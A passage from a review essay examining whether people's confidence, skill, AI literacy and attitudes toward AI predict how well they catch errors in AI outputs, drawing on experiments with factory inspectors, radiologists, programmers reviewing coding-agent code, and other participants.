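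Acceptance may therefore not bring good oversight. In the acceptance model, finding a tool useful is a main reason to use it. If finding it useful also makes people trust it, they could check it less. Some respondents described something like this. One had checked at first but became more trusting with long use, and another did not check because "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". But Kelley and colleagues did not analyse whether people who find AI useful report less checking. Their data on trust also come from a single questionnaire, so shared-method bias may inflate the odds ratios.

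### Is a tool that feels easy checked better or less?

Ease of use could help or hinder oversight. An overseer who spends little effort on operating a tool has more attention left for judging its output, which fits the Saudi finding that people intend to verify less when they find AI answers demanding. But an overseer also has no reason to pause over an answer that is effortless to read. Much may depend on whether the tool is easy to use or its answers are easy to check. For example, a chatbot that returns one fluent paragraph without sources is easy to use, but its answer can be very hard to check.

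Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran two experiments that measured both ease of use and errors caught. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers, chosen at random, saw only the score. The others also saw a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks where the AI detected a possible fault. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either the score alone or the score and a heat map. Participants in both experiments then filled in Davis's questionnaires on ease of use and usefulness. The last two rows of the table show the average answer to the six questions in each questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 7.

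| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Perceived ease of use | 4.87 | 5.15 | 5.20 | 5.40 |
| Perceived usefulness | 5.05 | 5.08 | 5.00 | 5.21 |

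The heat maps led the factory workers to overrule more of the AI's wrong predictions and follow more of its right ones. The workers took about five seconds per image with or without the heat maps, so they did not improve by checking for longer. A plausible reason is that the heat maps showed them where to look, which made the AI's predictions easier to check against the board.

The radiologists with heat maps followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate overall, because the AI was usually right, but it looks more like they were readier to agree with the AI than better at spotting its mistakes. Senoner and colleagues do not report a statistical test of whether the radiologists with heat maps overruled fewer wrong predictions. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only about five of the 50 X-rays, so the drop may be due to chance or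 to the particular images.

The questionnaire ratings reflected little of how the heat maps affected performance. Factory workers with heat maps found 11 percentage points more defects than those without, but rated the tool as hardly any more useful. Radiologists with heat maps rated the tool as slightly easier to use and slightly more useful than those without, but they found no more lesions and overruled fewer of the tool's mistakes. Judging by usefulness ratings alone, the heat maps would have seemed more beneficial in the hospital task than in the factory task, where they did more to improve error detection.

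Ratings in the factory may have been flat because each worker used only one version of the tool, so those with heat maps could not know how many defects they would have missed without them. Workers with heat maps did rate the AI's performance higher relative to their expectations, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 5.0 for the others. But the AI's scores were the same in both groups, so the workers seem to have credited the AI with an improvement in their own inspection.

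Senoner and colleagues also gave the factory task to people recruited online who had no experience of the work. Among participants who saw heat maps, these novices rated the tool easier to use than the factory workers did (5.87 against 5.15) and more useful (5.97 against 5.08), but they overruled only 79.1% of its wrong predictions, compared with 96.9% for the workers. The novices had to imagine that they worked in a factory, and they may have rated more generously. Even so, choosing inspectors by their ease-of-use ratings would have favored the group that overruled fewer of the tool's errors.

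These comparisons are between group averages. Senoner and colleagues do not report whether the workers who found the tool easiest to use caught more or fewer errors than other workers, so their results don't show whether ease of use is a good guide for choosing overseers.

### Ratings of AI help that did not exist

People's ratings of a tool can also change when the tool stays the same. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested whether a description of AI help can act like a medical placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient that can make patients feel better because they expect it to. They told some participants that an assistant would adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to their mistakes, and others that an AI would adjust it by reading their stress through a webcam. A third group expected no help.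 Everyone actually solved the same 20 puzzles in random order, so the difficulty was never adjusted.

Participants who believed the puzzles were responding to their mistakes expected to do better than those without help, and afterwards they still thought they had. They solved 71% of the puzzles, the same as the group without help. The webcam group solved 68%, which was not significantly different.

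Kosch and colleagues also gave the UTAUT questionnaires to the two groups that believed they had help. Participants rated the sham assistants at around 4 out of 7 for ease of use. They considered the assistant that supposedly responded to mistakes significantly more useful than the one that supposedly read their stress, although neither did anything. In a second experiment, 75 people solved puzzles both with and without a sham webcam AI. They expected to solve about three more puzzles out of 40 with the AI, but solved 61% of the puzzles either way.

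An AI label can raise people's expectations of a tool without improving their ratings after they use it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In two of three rounds, they told the students that AI was improving the mouse's movements. The students' expectations rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 out of 7, but their error rates stayed between 8% and 9%. Their usability ratings did not rise either, and were lowest in the round with the most elaborate description of the AI, though this difference was not statistically reliable. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people may have judged the mouse realistically because they already knew how a mouse feels.

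These experiments show that people's beliefs about how much an AI helps them can rise without any change in how well they perform. This matters most for surveys about tools people have barely used, since their answers may largely reflect what they have heard. The experiments do not show that a flattering description makes people worse overseers, because no participant had to check an AI output.

### What defenders of the model can reply

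The acceptance model was arguably meant only to predict whether people use a tool. That is worth predicting, because a radiologist who refuses to open a good tool gets no benefit from it. Di Stefano and colleagues describe both the original model and UTAUT as robust for various technologies in healthcare, but they doubt that either fully captures how people respond to AI.

Shared-method bias is also less of a problem for the best acceptance studies than for a single survey. When Venkatesh and colleagues developed UTAUT, they surveyed employees several times over a few months and measured use from system logs, so a wish to appear responsible can't explain a correlation between employees' answers and their logged use.

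Defenders can add that self-reports carry information, particularly after people have tried a task. In the first placebo experiment, many people were wrong about whether an AI had helped them, but their ratings of their own performance afterward had a correlation of 0.40 with the share of puzzles they had solved.

These are good reasons to trust the model's predictions about use, but use is a poor measure of oversight. A system log would show the same amount of use for an overseer who examines every output and one who approves every output unread. To test whether self-efficacy and perceived ease of use also predict oversight, researchers would have to measure both before people start work, plant errors in the outputs they receive, and record their checks and the errors they catch. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed already include both ratings and behaviour, so researchers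 may be able to test some of these relationships by comparing individual participants in existing data.

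## Does self-confidence help people decide when to overrule an AI?

Self-efficacy is a general belief, but an overseer has to decide whether to overrule the AI on each output. Self-confidence in the particular case could guide that decision. When software disagrees with a radiologist's reading, she has reason to keep her reading if she is nearly certain of it and to defer to the software if she is guessing.

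### Comparing two kinds of confidence

In 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated factory process, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. People generally used the automatic controllers when they trusted them more than they trusted themselves, and took over by hand when the reverse was true. An overseer can make the same comparison for a single AI output, following the AI if their confidence in it is higher than their self-confidence and otherwise keeping their own verdict.

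It makes sense for people to overrule an AI when they are more confident in themselves than in the AI, if both kinds of confidence are accurate. Suppose a radiologist is right more often than her software on a certain kind of case. The cases they both get right count equally toward their totals, so she must be right alone more often than the software is. She is therefore more likely to be right when they disagree about a case of that kind. The same reasoning favors the software if it is right more often.

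The radiologist doesn't know h or a, though. She only has her impressions of them, and the rule is as good as those impressions.

An invented example shows how the comparison rule can go wrong. A radiologist checks 200 scans for bleeding, 100 of a familiar kind and 100 of an unusual kind. Working alone, she is right on 90% of the familiar scans and 60% of the unusual ones. The software is right on 80% of each kind, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. The table shows what happens if she follows the rule with different levels of confidence. Her skill is the same in every row.

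| Radiologist | Her confidence (familiar / unusual) | Software's stated confidence | Wrong readings accepted over her own right one | Right readings rejected | Final verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% / 60% | 80% | 12 | 8 | 170 of 200 |
| Overconfident | 95% / 85% | 80% | 0 | 40 | 150 of 200 |
| Underconfident | 75% / 50% | 80% | 30 | 0 | 160 of 200 |
| Calibrated, with overconfident software | 90% / 60% | 95% | 30 | 0 | 160 of 200 |

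The overconfident radiologist always keeps her own verdict, so she rejects all 40 of the software's correct readings that contradict hers. The underconfident radiologist abandons 30 correct verdicts because she always defers to the software. A calibrated radiologist abandons the same 30 if the software reports 95% confidence and she believes it. In all four rows, comparing confidence cannot help her on another 10 scans, because she and the software agree on the same wrong answer.

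Her calibration doesn't have to be perfect. If she were 85% sure of familiar scans and 70% sure of unusual ones, both figures would be off, but she would make the same choices as the calibrated radiologist because each figure is on the correct side of 80%. However, she does need to know which scans she reads well, not just her average accuracy. She gets 75% of all the scans right, but if she were 75% sure of every one, she would always follow the software.

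### People who overrate themselves

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people who overrate their performance rely too little on an AI. The researchers recruited 249 people online and gave them sets of six logic questions, each with four possible answers. Participants answered a question, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI got four of the six questions in each set right. After finishing a set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right, and the researchers grouped them by how that estimate compared with their actual score. The table gives the averages for the first set.

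| | Underrated themselves | Rated themselves accurately | Overrated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched when wrong at first and the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Held out when right at first and the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overrated themselves relied too little on the AI, much like the overconfident radiologist. They accepted its correction for only 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected. But unlike the radiologist, they often abandoned correct answers. They resisted wrong advice no better than people who rated themselves accurately, and perhaps worse, although that difference was not statistically significant. Each person had at most two chances to resist wrong advice, because the AI gave only two wrong answers in a set.

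The way He and colleagues formed the groups may explain part of this. If every participant had estimated four right answers out of six, those who scored three or fewer would count as overrating themselves and those who scored five or six as underrating themselves, though all were equally confident. The groups would then differ in accuracy even if confidence had no effect. The estimates also covered answers participants gave after seeing the AI's advice, so they partly reflect confidence in the AI.

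The experiment therefore shows that people who overrate themselves on a task tend to use AI advice badly on the same task, but not that overrating themselves is the cause. A tutorial that made people's self-ratings more accurate didn't significantly improve how well they relied on AI advice overall.

### Does calibration improve reliance?

In the first experiment in *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), 94 people read 20 short profiles and guessed whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants stated their confidence in each guess, from 50% to 100%, then saw the AI's prediction and made a final decision. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 profiles.

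The researchers scored each participant's calibration with a measure called expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the guesses into groups by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (guesses in group ÷ all guesses) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

For example, suppose someone is 90% sure of each of ten guesses and 60% sure of each of ten others, and gets six right in each set. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 points and 0 points, so the ECE is 15 points. The ECE averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction, so overconfidence on some cases can't cancel out underconfidence on others.

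Participants with larger calibration errors tended to show more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34). The comparison rule predicts this, but a lack of skill could produce the same pattern. Confidence could not go below 50%, so a participant who was right on 40% of the profiles would be overconfident whatever they reported. Ma and colleagues also counted a wrong final answer as over-reliance whenever the AI was wrong too, even if the participant had made the same mistake before seeing its prediction. People who are bad at guessing incomes would therefore tend to score badly on calibration and on both kinds of reliance.

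A later experiment with 117 people gives better evidence, because the researchers chose at random whose confidence to calibrate. Of these, 57 first practised on profiles with feedback on whether their confidence matched their results, and the other 60 did not. After the feedback, people's confidence was closer to their accuracy. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often sided with whichever was more confident. They also under-relied on the AI less and made more accurate decisions, but their over-reliance did not fall. The feedback included the right answers, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from people getting better at guessing incomes.

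The way the researchers defined under-reliance and over-reliance may explain why only under-reliance fell. There were two possible answers, so people who ended up wrong when the AI was right had nearly always disagreed with it at first and then kept their own answer. Better-calibrated confidence could have changed that decision. Over-reliance, however, included some people who had already made the AI's mistake before seeing its prediction. They had no disagreement to settle, so the comparison rule could not help them. Over-reliance is also harder to measure in a short experiment with an AI that is usually right, because there are few wrong predictions to accept.

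### Ability and knowing one's ability

A person's ability and their beliefs about it are hard to tell apart in these experiments. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. According to their account of the design, quoted by the blogger himaginary (2024) in *AIと作業することで裨益する人についての基礎*, they asked 732 participants how likely it was that each of 160 people in photographs was over 21. Randomly chosen participants saw an AI's estimate for some of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than the average participant but less accurate than the best, and participants knew this.

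According to the journal version, *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, the AI improved performance more for people with low ability. Among people of equal ability, those with accurate beliefs about their own ability benefited more. People with low ability who knew their ability was low gained the most.

The comparison rule explains why. Suppose three people know that an AI classifies 75% of photographs correctly. Ana classifies 65% correctly and knows it, so she follows the AI and gains 10 percentage points. Ben also classifies 65% correctly but believes he gets 85% right, so he ignores the AI and gains nothing. Carla classifies 85% correctly but believes she gets 65% right, so she follows the AI and loses 10 points. Ana and Carla are equally confident, but Carla is harmed by following the AI because she underestimates her own accuracy.

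Caplin and colleagues also calculated that AI would reduce the inequality between strong and weak performers nearly twice as much if everyone were calibrated. This is an estimate, since the researchers did not remove anyone's miscalibration. It also concerns overall accuracy, and an overseer's employer may care more about one kind of mistake than the other.

### How general beliefs affect single cases

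To follow the comparison rule, an overseer would have to judge her chances of being right separately for each output. Spitzer and Holstein (2026), in *Believing vs. Achieving*, examined how far people do this. Before starting, 240 participants rated their own and the AI's general ability to classify people's incomes. For each of 12 profiles, they then rated how well suited they and the AI were to the case, and chose whether to classify it themselves or delegate it to the AI. They did not see the AI's answer or find out who had been right.

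Participants' general beliefs about their own ability and the AI's carried over strongly to their ratings for specific profiles. Among those who received no further information, people who rated their general ability 10 points higher out of 100 rated themselves about 5.5 points higher on the average profile. For beliefs about the AI, the figure was 4.7 points. Other participants could look at charts showing how income varied with age, education and other features, or how accurate the AI was for different groups. The charts did not significantly weaken the link between general and specific self-ratings, but participants who had both kinds of chart relied much less on their general beliefs about the AI, with the figure falling from 4.7 points to about 1.

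Spitzer and Holstein describe the general beliefs as anchors, starting points from which people adjust too little. The link between people's general self-ratings and their ratings on individual cases doesn't prove a bias by itself, because someone who is good at a task should rate themselves highly both in general and on most cases. To show a bias, a study would need to test how well people adjust their self-ratings from case to case.

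The researchers subtracted each participant's general self-rating from their self-rating on each profile. Participants who felt more capable than usual on a profile were much less likely to delegate it to the AI. They were also slightly less likely to end up with the right answer, whether it came from them or the AI. In the group without charts, an increase in this difference large enough to halve the odds of delegating would reduce the odds of a right answer by only about 8%.

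A small effect on results is unsurprising, since delegating matters only when one of the two, the person or the AI, would be right and the other wrong. The direction of the effect is more worrying, because extra confidence should have gone with better results if people felt most capable on the profiles they could judge best. Differences between participants may explain some of this, since the gap between case and general ratings is also large for people who rated their general ability low and then rated themselves normally on each case.

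Delegating is closer to an overseer's initial decision about whether to check an AI output than to overruling one, because the participants had no output to examine.

### Confidence that comes from the AI

The comparison rule treats self-confidence and confidence in the AI as separate estimates, but an AI's answers can influence both. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes several experiments on this.

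In experiments with 301 participants, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An overseer who weighs this inflated confidence in the model against her confidence in her own judgment will defer to the model too often, even if her confidence in herself is perfectly calibrated.

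In another experiment, Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and that this effect lasted after the AI was removed. If an AI that sounds certain also makes people more certain of themselves, high self-confidence is a poor reason to overrule it.

AI help can also make it harder for people to judge their own performance. Koch reports that Fernandes and colleagues gave people logic problems from a law school admission test and let them use a language model. In the first of two studies, 246 participants scored about three points above the usual level but overestimated their scores by about four points. Without AI, weak performers usually overestimate themselves more than strong performers do, but this difference shrank or disappeared when people used it, so a modest self-rating was weaker evidence that someone was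 good at the task.

Most of these experiments recruited ordinary people for unfamiliar tasks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave the team's final answer. When the humans and an AI disagreed, choosing between their answers by the AI's confidence score was hardly better than chance. In another part of the game, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ.

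Agreement from an AI also misled the players. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of its AI teammates gave the same answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this, and Gor and colleagues attribute it to overconfidence in their first answers. Agreement between two sources usually makes an answer more likely to be right, but it is weaker evidence when a question can lead people and AI systems to the same wrong answer.

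Players could also mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering on the team's behalf. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have with their AI teammates always active. The exception was a strong team that muted them too readily. Despite their experience with the subject, these players evidently didn't know exactly when to trust themselves over the AI.

### Confidence and the effort to check

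Self-confidence may also affect oversight before there is any disagreement, by making people more willing to examine an output. This could explain why a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues linked self-confidence to more critical thinking and confidence in the AI to less. A lawyer who believes she can judge an argument has a reason to read an AI's draft closely, but she may see no point in doing so if she thinks the AI knows better.

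But both confidence and critical thinking were self-reported, and people who like to think of themselves as competent may also like to think of themselves as critical. Spitzer and Holstein's findings are another reason for caution, because participants who felt more capable than usual did more of the work themselves without getting better results.

Koch proposes that confidence based on expertise or on feedback about past results encourages people to check the AI's output, while confidence based on how polished the output looks makes them stop checking. This would explain why self-confidence seems helpful in the survey and harmful in some of the experiments. It is still a hypothesis, since the survey did not record where workers' confidence came from.

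### Level or calibration?

Well-calibrated self-confidence seems to matter more than high self-confidence for getting decisions right. Caplin and colleagues found that better calibration made AI assistance more valuable among people of equal ability, and Ma and colleagues got better decisions from people whose confidence they had calibrated. High self-confidence is justified when someone is better than the AI on the case at hand, but harmful when they are worse.

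Whether a miscalibrated person relies on an AI too little or too much depends mostly on their level of self-confidence. There is fairly good evidence that too much self-confidence leads to under-reliance. People who overrated themselves rejected more correct advice, and calibrating people's self-confidence reduced under-reliance in a randomised experiment. Too little self-confidence plausibly leads to over-reliance, but the experiments support this less well. Calibration did not reduce over-reliance in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, and the people who underrated themselves in the experiment by He and colleagues were the best at resisting wrong advice, perhaps because they were also the most skilled.

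Very confident overseers may still miss errors, although an organisation that mainly fears missed errors might want to choose them. In the invented example, the overconfident radiologist never accepted a wrong reading that contradicted her own, but this protected her only on scans she had already read correctly. A programmer who reviews an agent's code usually has no version of her own to defend. If she overlooks a defect, she may be highly confident that the code is right and so have no reason to look again.

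## Do programming skill and knowledge of AI make people better at finding errors?

Skilled programmers can also overlook a defect and feel sure of the code, but there is some evidence that their skill helps them overlook fewer defects. The evidence that knowledge of AI helps is weaker, partly because researchers usually ask people how much they know instead of testing them.

### Programming skill and silent defects

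In the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, each participant had six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, contained a silent defect (an error that the automated checks missed) in two, and failed the checks in two, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could hand over their code only once it passed the checks, so they had to deal with the visible failures. The silent defects tested whether they could find an error without a warning.

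Participants rated their own Python skill. Beginners could write simple scripts, intermediate programmers were comfortable with functions and common libraries, and advanced programmers could write complex programs.

| Self-rated Python skill | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The rank correlation between skill and defects fixed was 0.34. If skill made no difference, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 4% of the time (p = .041). With only 36 people, the rough 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.01 to 0.6, so skill could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

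The beginners' 16.7% is two defects out of 12, and one more would have raised it to 25%. The correlation also does not adjust for which tasks people received, although some defects were far harder to find than others. With six beginners and seven advanced programmers, one group could easily have received easier defects by chance. Participants were between 19 and 35, so the results provide little evidence about engineers with decades of experience.

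A greater readiness to flag outputs is unlikely to explain the link, because participants in this experiment had to repair the code. A beginner who suspected a defect but could not locate it would get no credit.

Experience with agentic tools showed no such link (p > .48), though an experiment of this size could miss a modest difference.

### Knowing which test to run

The six silent defects suggest why Python skill might help when experience with agents does not.

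| What the function should do | Silent defect | Test that exposes it | Fixed | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that run back to back | A class that starts exactly when another ends | 8% | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | One member who checks in to two classes | 25% | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading in the log, not the latest | A log with readings out of order | 33% | 4.00 |
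| Build a queue from a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 45% | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Separates tags that differ only in capitals | "HIIT" and "hiit" together | 50% | 3.83 |
| Add up a member's charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 75% | 4.50 |

Each function gives right answers for many inputs and wrong answers for one kind. In the hardest task, the agent had written "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than". If one class runs from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11, the function wrongly joins them. Programmers often make mistakes at boundaries like this in their own code, so programming experience, rather than knowledge of agents, gives someone a reason to test a class that starts just as another ends.

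One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capitals and lower case, tried an input that did, and saw the function fail. Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to "handle edge cases", which left the agent to decide what they were. Both took an extra step to check the code, but only the first had worked out what might be wrong with it.

### High confidence in missed defects

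Participants gave little sign of knowing when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 when they handed over the work. In the second round, their average confidence was 4.22 when they had fixed the defect and 3.94 when they had not. In the class-scheduling task, only one person in 12 fixed the defect, yet average confidence was 4.08.

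Dissanayake and colleagues add that less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. One participant understood the expected output "but not all of the implementation" and accepted the code after running the tests. Koch suggests that this may be common because novices who use AI can produce work that looks like an expert's. They then lose some of the warning they would usually get from seeing that their essay or program looks like a novice's work.

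Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when comparing ratings from the same person. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect but missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not spend more time or run more tests than others. An employer could therefore learn something by asking an overseer whether she checked an output as carefully as usual, but not by comparing her rating with a colleague's.

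Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding the defect must account for some of this difference, because repairs take time. Participants who found the defect also spent a larger share of the task not typing (62% compared with 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

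Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful and that one task with correct code was enough to undo this. They call the evidence suggestive because only six participants had the correct task in between.

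The 9% rate is also hard to explain as extra care wearing off. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure, so the rate should have returned to about 39%. Either a success after a failure makes people less careful than they were at the start, or the six participants were unusually weak or unlucky. The counts of 12 and one fixed defects add up to 13 out of 35, or 37%, but the paper gives an overall rate of 40% after a visible failure, which would be 14. If the missing defect belongs to the small group, that group's rate is 18% rather than 9%.

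### An experiment where skill made no detectable difference

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, whether assertions that language models had written for short functions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. Programmers use assertions to test whether a function works, so a wrong assertion can make them reject a correct function.

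Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Counting a verdict of "incorrect" as a flag, the hit rate is 49% and the false-alarm rate is 26%, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.6 and a response bias (c) of about 0.3. The group was therefore poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones and somewhat inclined to approve. Average confidence was about 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether the participant judged it correctly.

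One of the functions returned the items that two lists share, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion failed whenever a shared item appeared twice in the first list. Ninety-two per cent of participants recognised the correct assertion as correct, but 10% recognised the incorrect one as incorrect. A single well-chosen input would have exposed the error, as with the coding agent's defects.

Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that accuracy depended on programming experience, Python expertise, practice in writing assertions or use of language models. Their finding conflicts with the result for Python skill in the coding-agent experiment and is based on more data, about 720 judgments compared with 71 silent-defect cases.

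The two results may be compatible. Most participants in the assertion study had at least moderate Python skill, so there were few beginners to compare them with. They also judged the assertions in an online survey, whereas participants in the coding-agent experiment had an editor and a place to run examples. If skilled programmers are better mainly at designing tests, their advantage would shrink when they can only read the code. But it is hard to rule out the simpler explanation that the correlation among the 36 participants was partly due to chance.

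Kaufman and Murali then asked ten other programmers to think aloud as they judged five assertions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided an assertion was wrong, they worked through an input on which it would fail. In 14 of those 18 cases, they did this to confirm a suspicion they already had. They seldom looked for a failure in an assertion that seemed fine. Participants used intuition in 12 of the 50 responses, and those 12 included seven of the 11 wrong responses.

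A programmer who tries to break only the code that looks suspicious will miss errors in code that looks right, even if she is good at breaking code. Time may also matter, since participants took 123 seconds on average when they recognised an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. They had nothing to repair, so repairs cannot explain the difference, but confirming a suspicion may explain some of it.

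### People who say they understand AI

An overseer who knows how AI systems work might be better at anticipating their mistakes. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports relevant data from the logic-problem experiments that Koch describes. Participants answered 20 questions with ChatGPT's help, estimated their scores, and then filled in a 31-item AI literacy questionnaire that scored technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use separately.

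People who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was 0.21 among 246 participants in the first study and 0.20 among 245 in the second. The effect is small. In the first study, the average participant overestimated by about 3.5 questions, and someone whose self-rating was one standard deviation higher overestimated by about 0.8 more. In the second study, the confidence of people with higher self-ratings was also a less reliable guide to which of their answers were right (a correlation of −0.21). This correlation was weaker in the first study and not statistically significant.

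The link between self-reported understanding of AI and self-estimated scores may reflect shared-method bias, since people who generally think well of themselves will rate both highly. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited knowledge may overrate their AI literacy. In the second study, 207 people solved the problems without AI and overestimated their scores by about as much as the AI users did. Giving this group the literacy questionnaire would have tested the objection more directly, but they did not receive it, so we don't know whether the same link exists without AI.

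Participants' scores are more relevant to oversight. ChatGPT alone answered an average of 13.65 questions correctly, while participants who used it averaged 12.98 in the first study and 13.31 in the second. To beat ChatGPT, a participant had to reject some of its wrong answers and keep most of its right ones. If AI literacy helped with this, people with higher literacy should have scored higher, but none of the three literacy scores correlated significantly with performance in either study (correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.12).

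Knowing how language models fail helps people find errors only if they examine the output, and many participants may not have done so. In the first study, 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

### Tested and self-rated literacy

In *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy*, Das, Thompson and Bego (2026) compared what 212 engineering students said they knew about AI with what they knew when tested. The students were in the first week of their degree at the University of Louisville. They answered 11 multiple-choice questions about what generative AI is, how to use it and what ethical problems it raises. They also rated themselves on ten statements, such as whether they could evaluate a tool's capabilities and limitations after using it for a while.

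The correlation between test scores and self-ratings was 0.07, which is not significantly different from zero. Students who reported more experience with generative AI rated themselves higher but scored slightly lower.

| Prior experience with generative AI | Students | Test score (0–1) | Self-rating (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to minimal | 111 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Moderate to frequent | 101 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

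The test scores differ by about half a question out of 11, which is too little to conclude that using AI makes people ignorant of it. Most students in the second group were also not heavy users, since only nine of the 101 chose one of the top two levels of experience. The only thing they may have gained from experience is a higher opinion of their own skills.

The test itself was not very reliable. Its internal consistency, a measure of how well the answers to different questions go together, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect. An unreliable test weakens any correlation. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together gives a rough correction:

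0.07 / √(0.53 × 0.77) ≈ 0.11

Here 0.77 is the internal consistency of the self-ratings. Even after the correction, self-ratings would be a very weak predictor of tested knowledge, although with a sample of this size the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3. The two measures also covered partly different things. For example, one self-rating item was about always complying with ethical principles, and a student can know the principles without following them.

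Das and colleagues cite research by Jin and colleagues, who wrote the 20-question test from which these 11 questions came. In that research, students' scores on the full test predicted their performance on tasks with generative AI better than their self-ratings did. A test is therefore probably a better way to choose overseers than self-ratings. But multiple-choice questions also have limits. For example, one asks how a student should treat information that AI provides for an assignment, and answering that one should verify it is much easier than verifying it well.

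### A little knowledge and automation bias

A correlation can also be near zero when a relationship rises and then falls. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found such a pattern in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft in a simulated security task, and some received advice from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with limited knowledge of AI, then levelled off among those with the most.

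Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves. In their view, someone who knows a little about AI knows enough to be impressed by it but not enough to see its limits. If this is right, a short introduction to AI could make a complete beginner more likely to follow wrong advice, though longer courses may have a different effect. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the task, so people who identify aircraft for a living may respond differently.

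### How AI background affects the reading of explanations

People with an AI background may also misread an AI's explanations, though differently from other people. *The Who in XAI* (2024), by Upol Ehsan and colleagues, compared how people with and without an AI background responded to robots that explained their actions. One robot gave only numbers from its internal calculations, and both groups trusted the numbers too much. Those without an AI background tended to take them as a sign of intelligence because they looked mathematical and hard to understand. Those with an AI background tended to assume that they could use the numbers to diagnose the robot's behaviour, even when they could not say what the numbers meant.

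Technical knowledge therefore gave people a different reason to trust the explanation. This mistake may be harder to correct, because people who believe they could diagnose a fault have less reason to test whether they can. Ehsan and colleagues studied how people perceived the explanations but did not count how many errors they caught, so the size of the effect on oversight is unknown.

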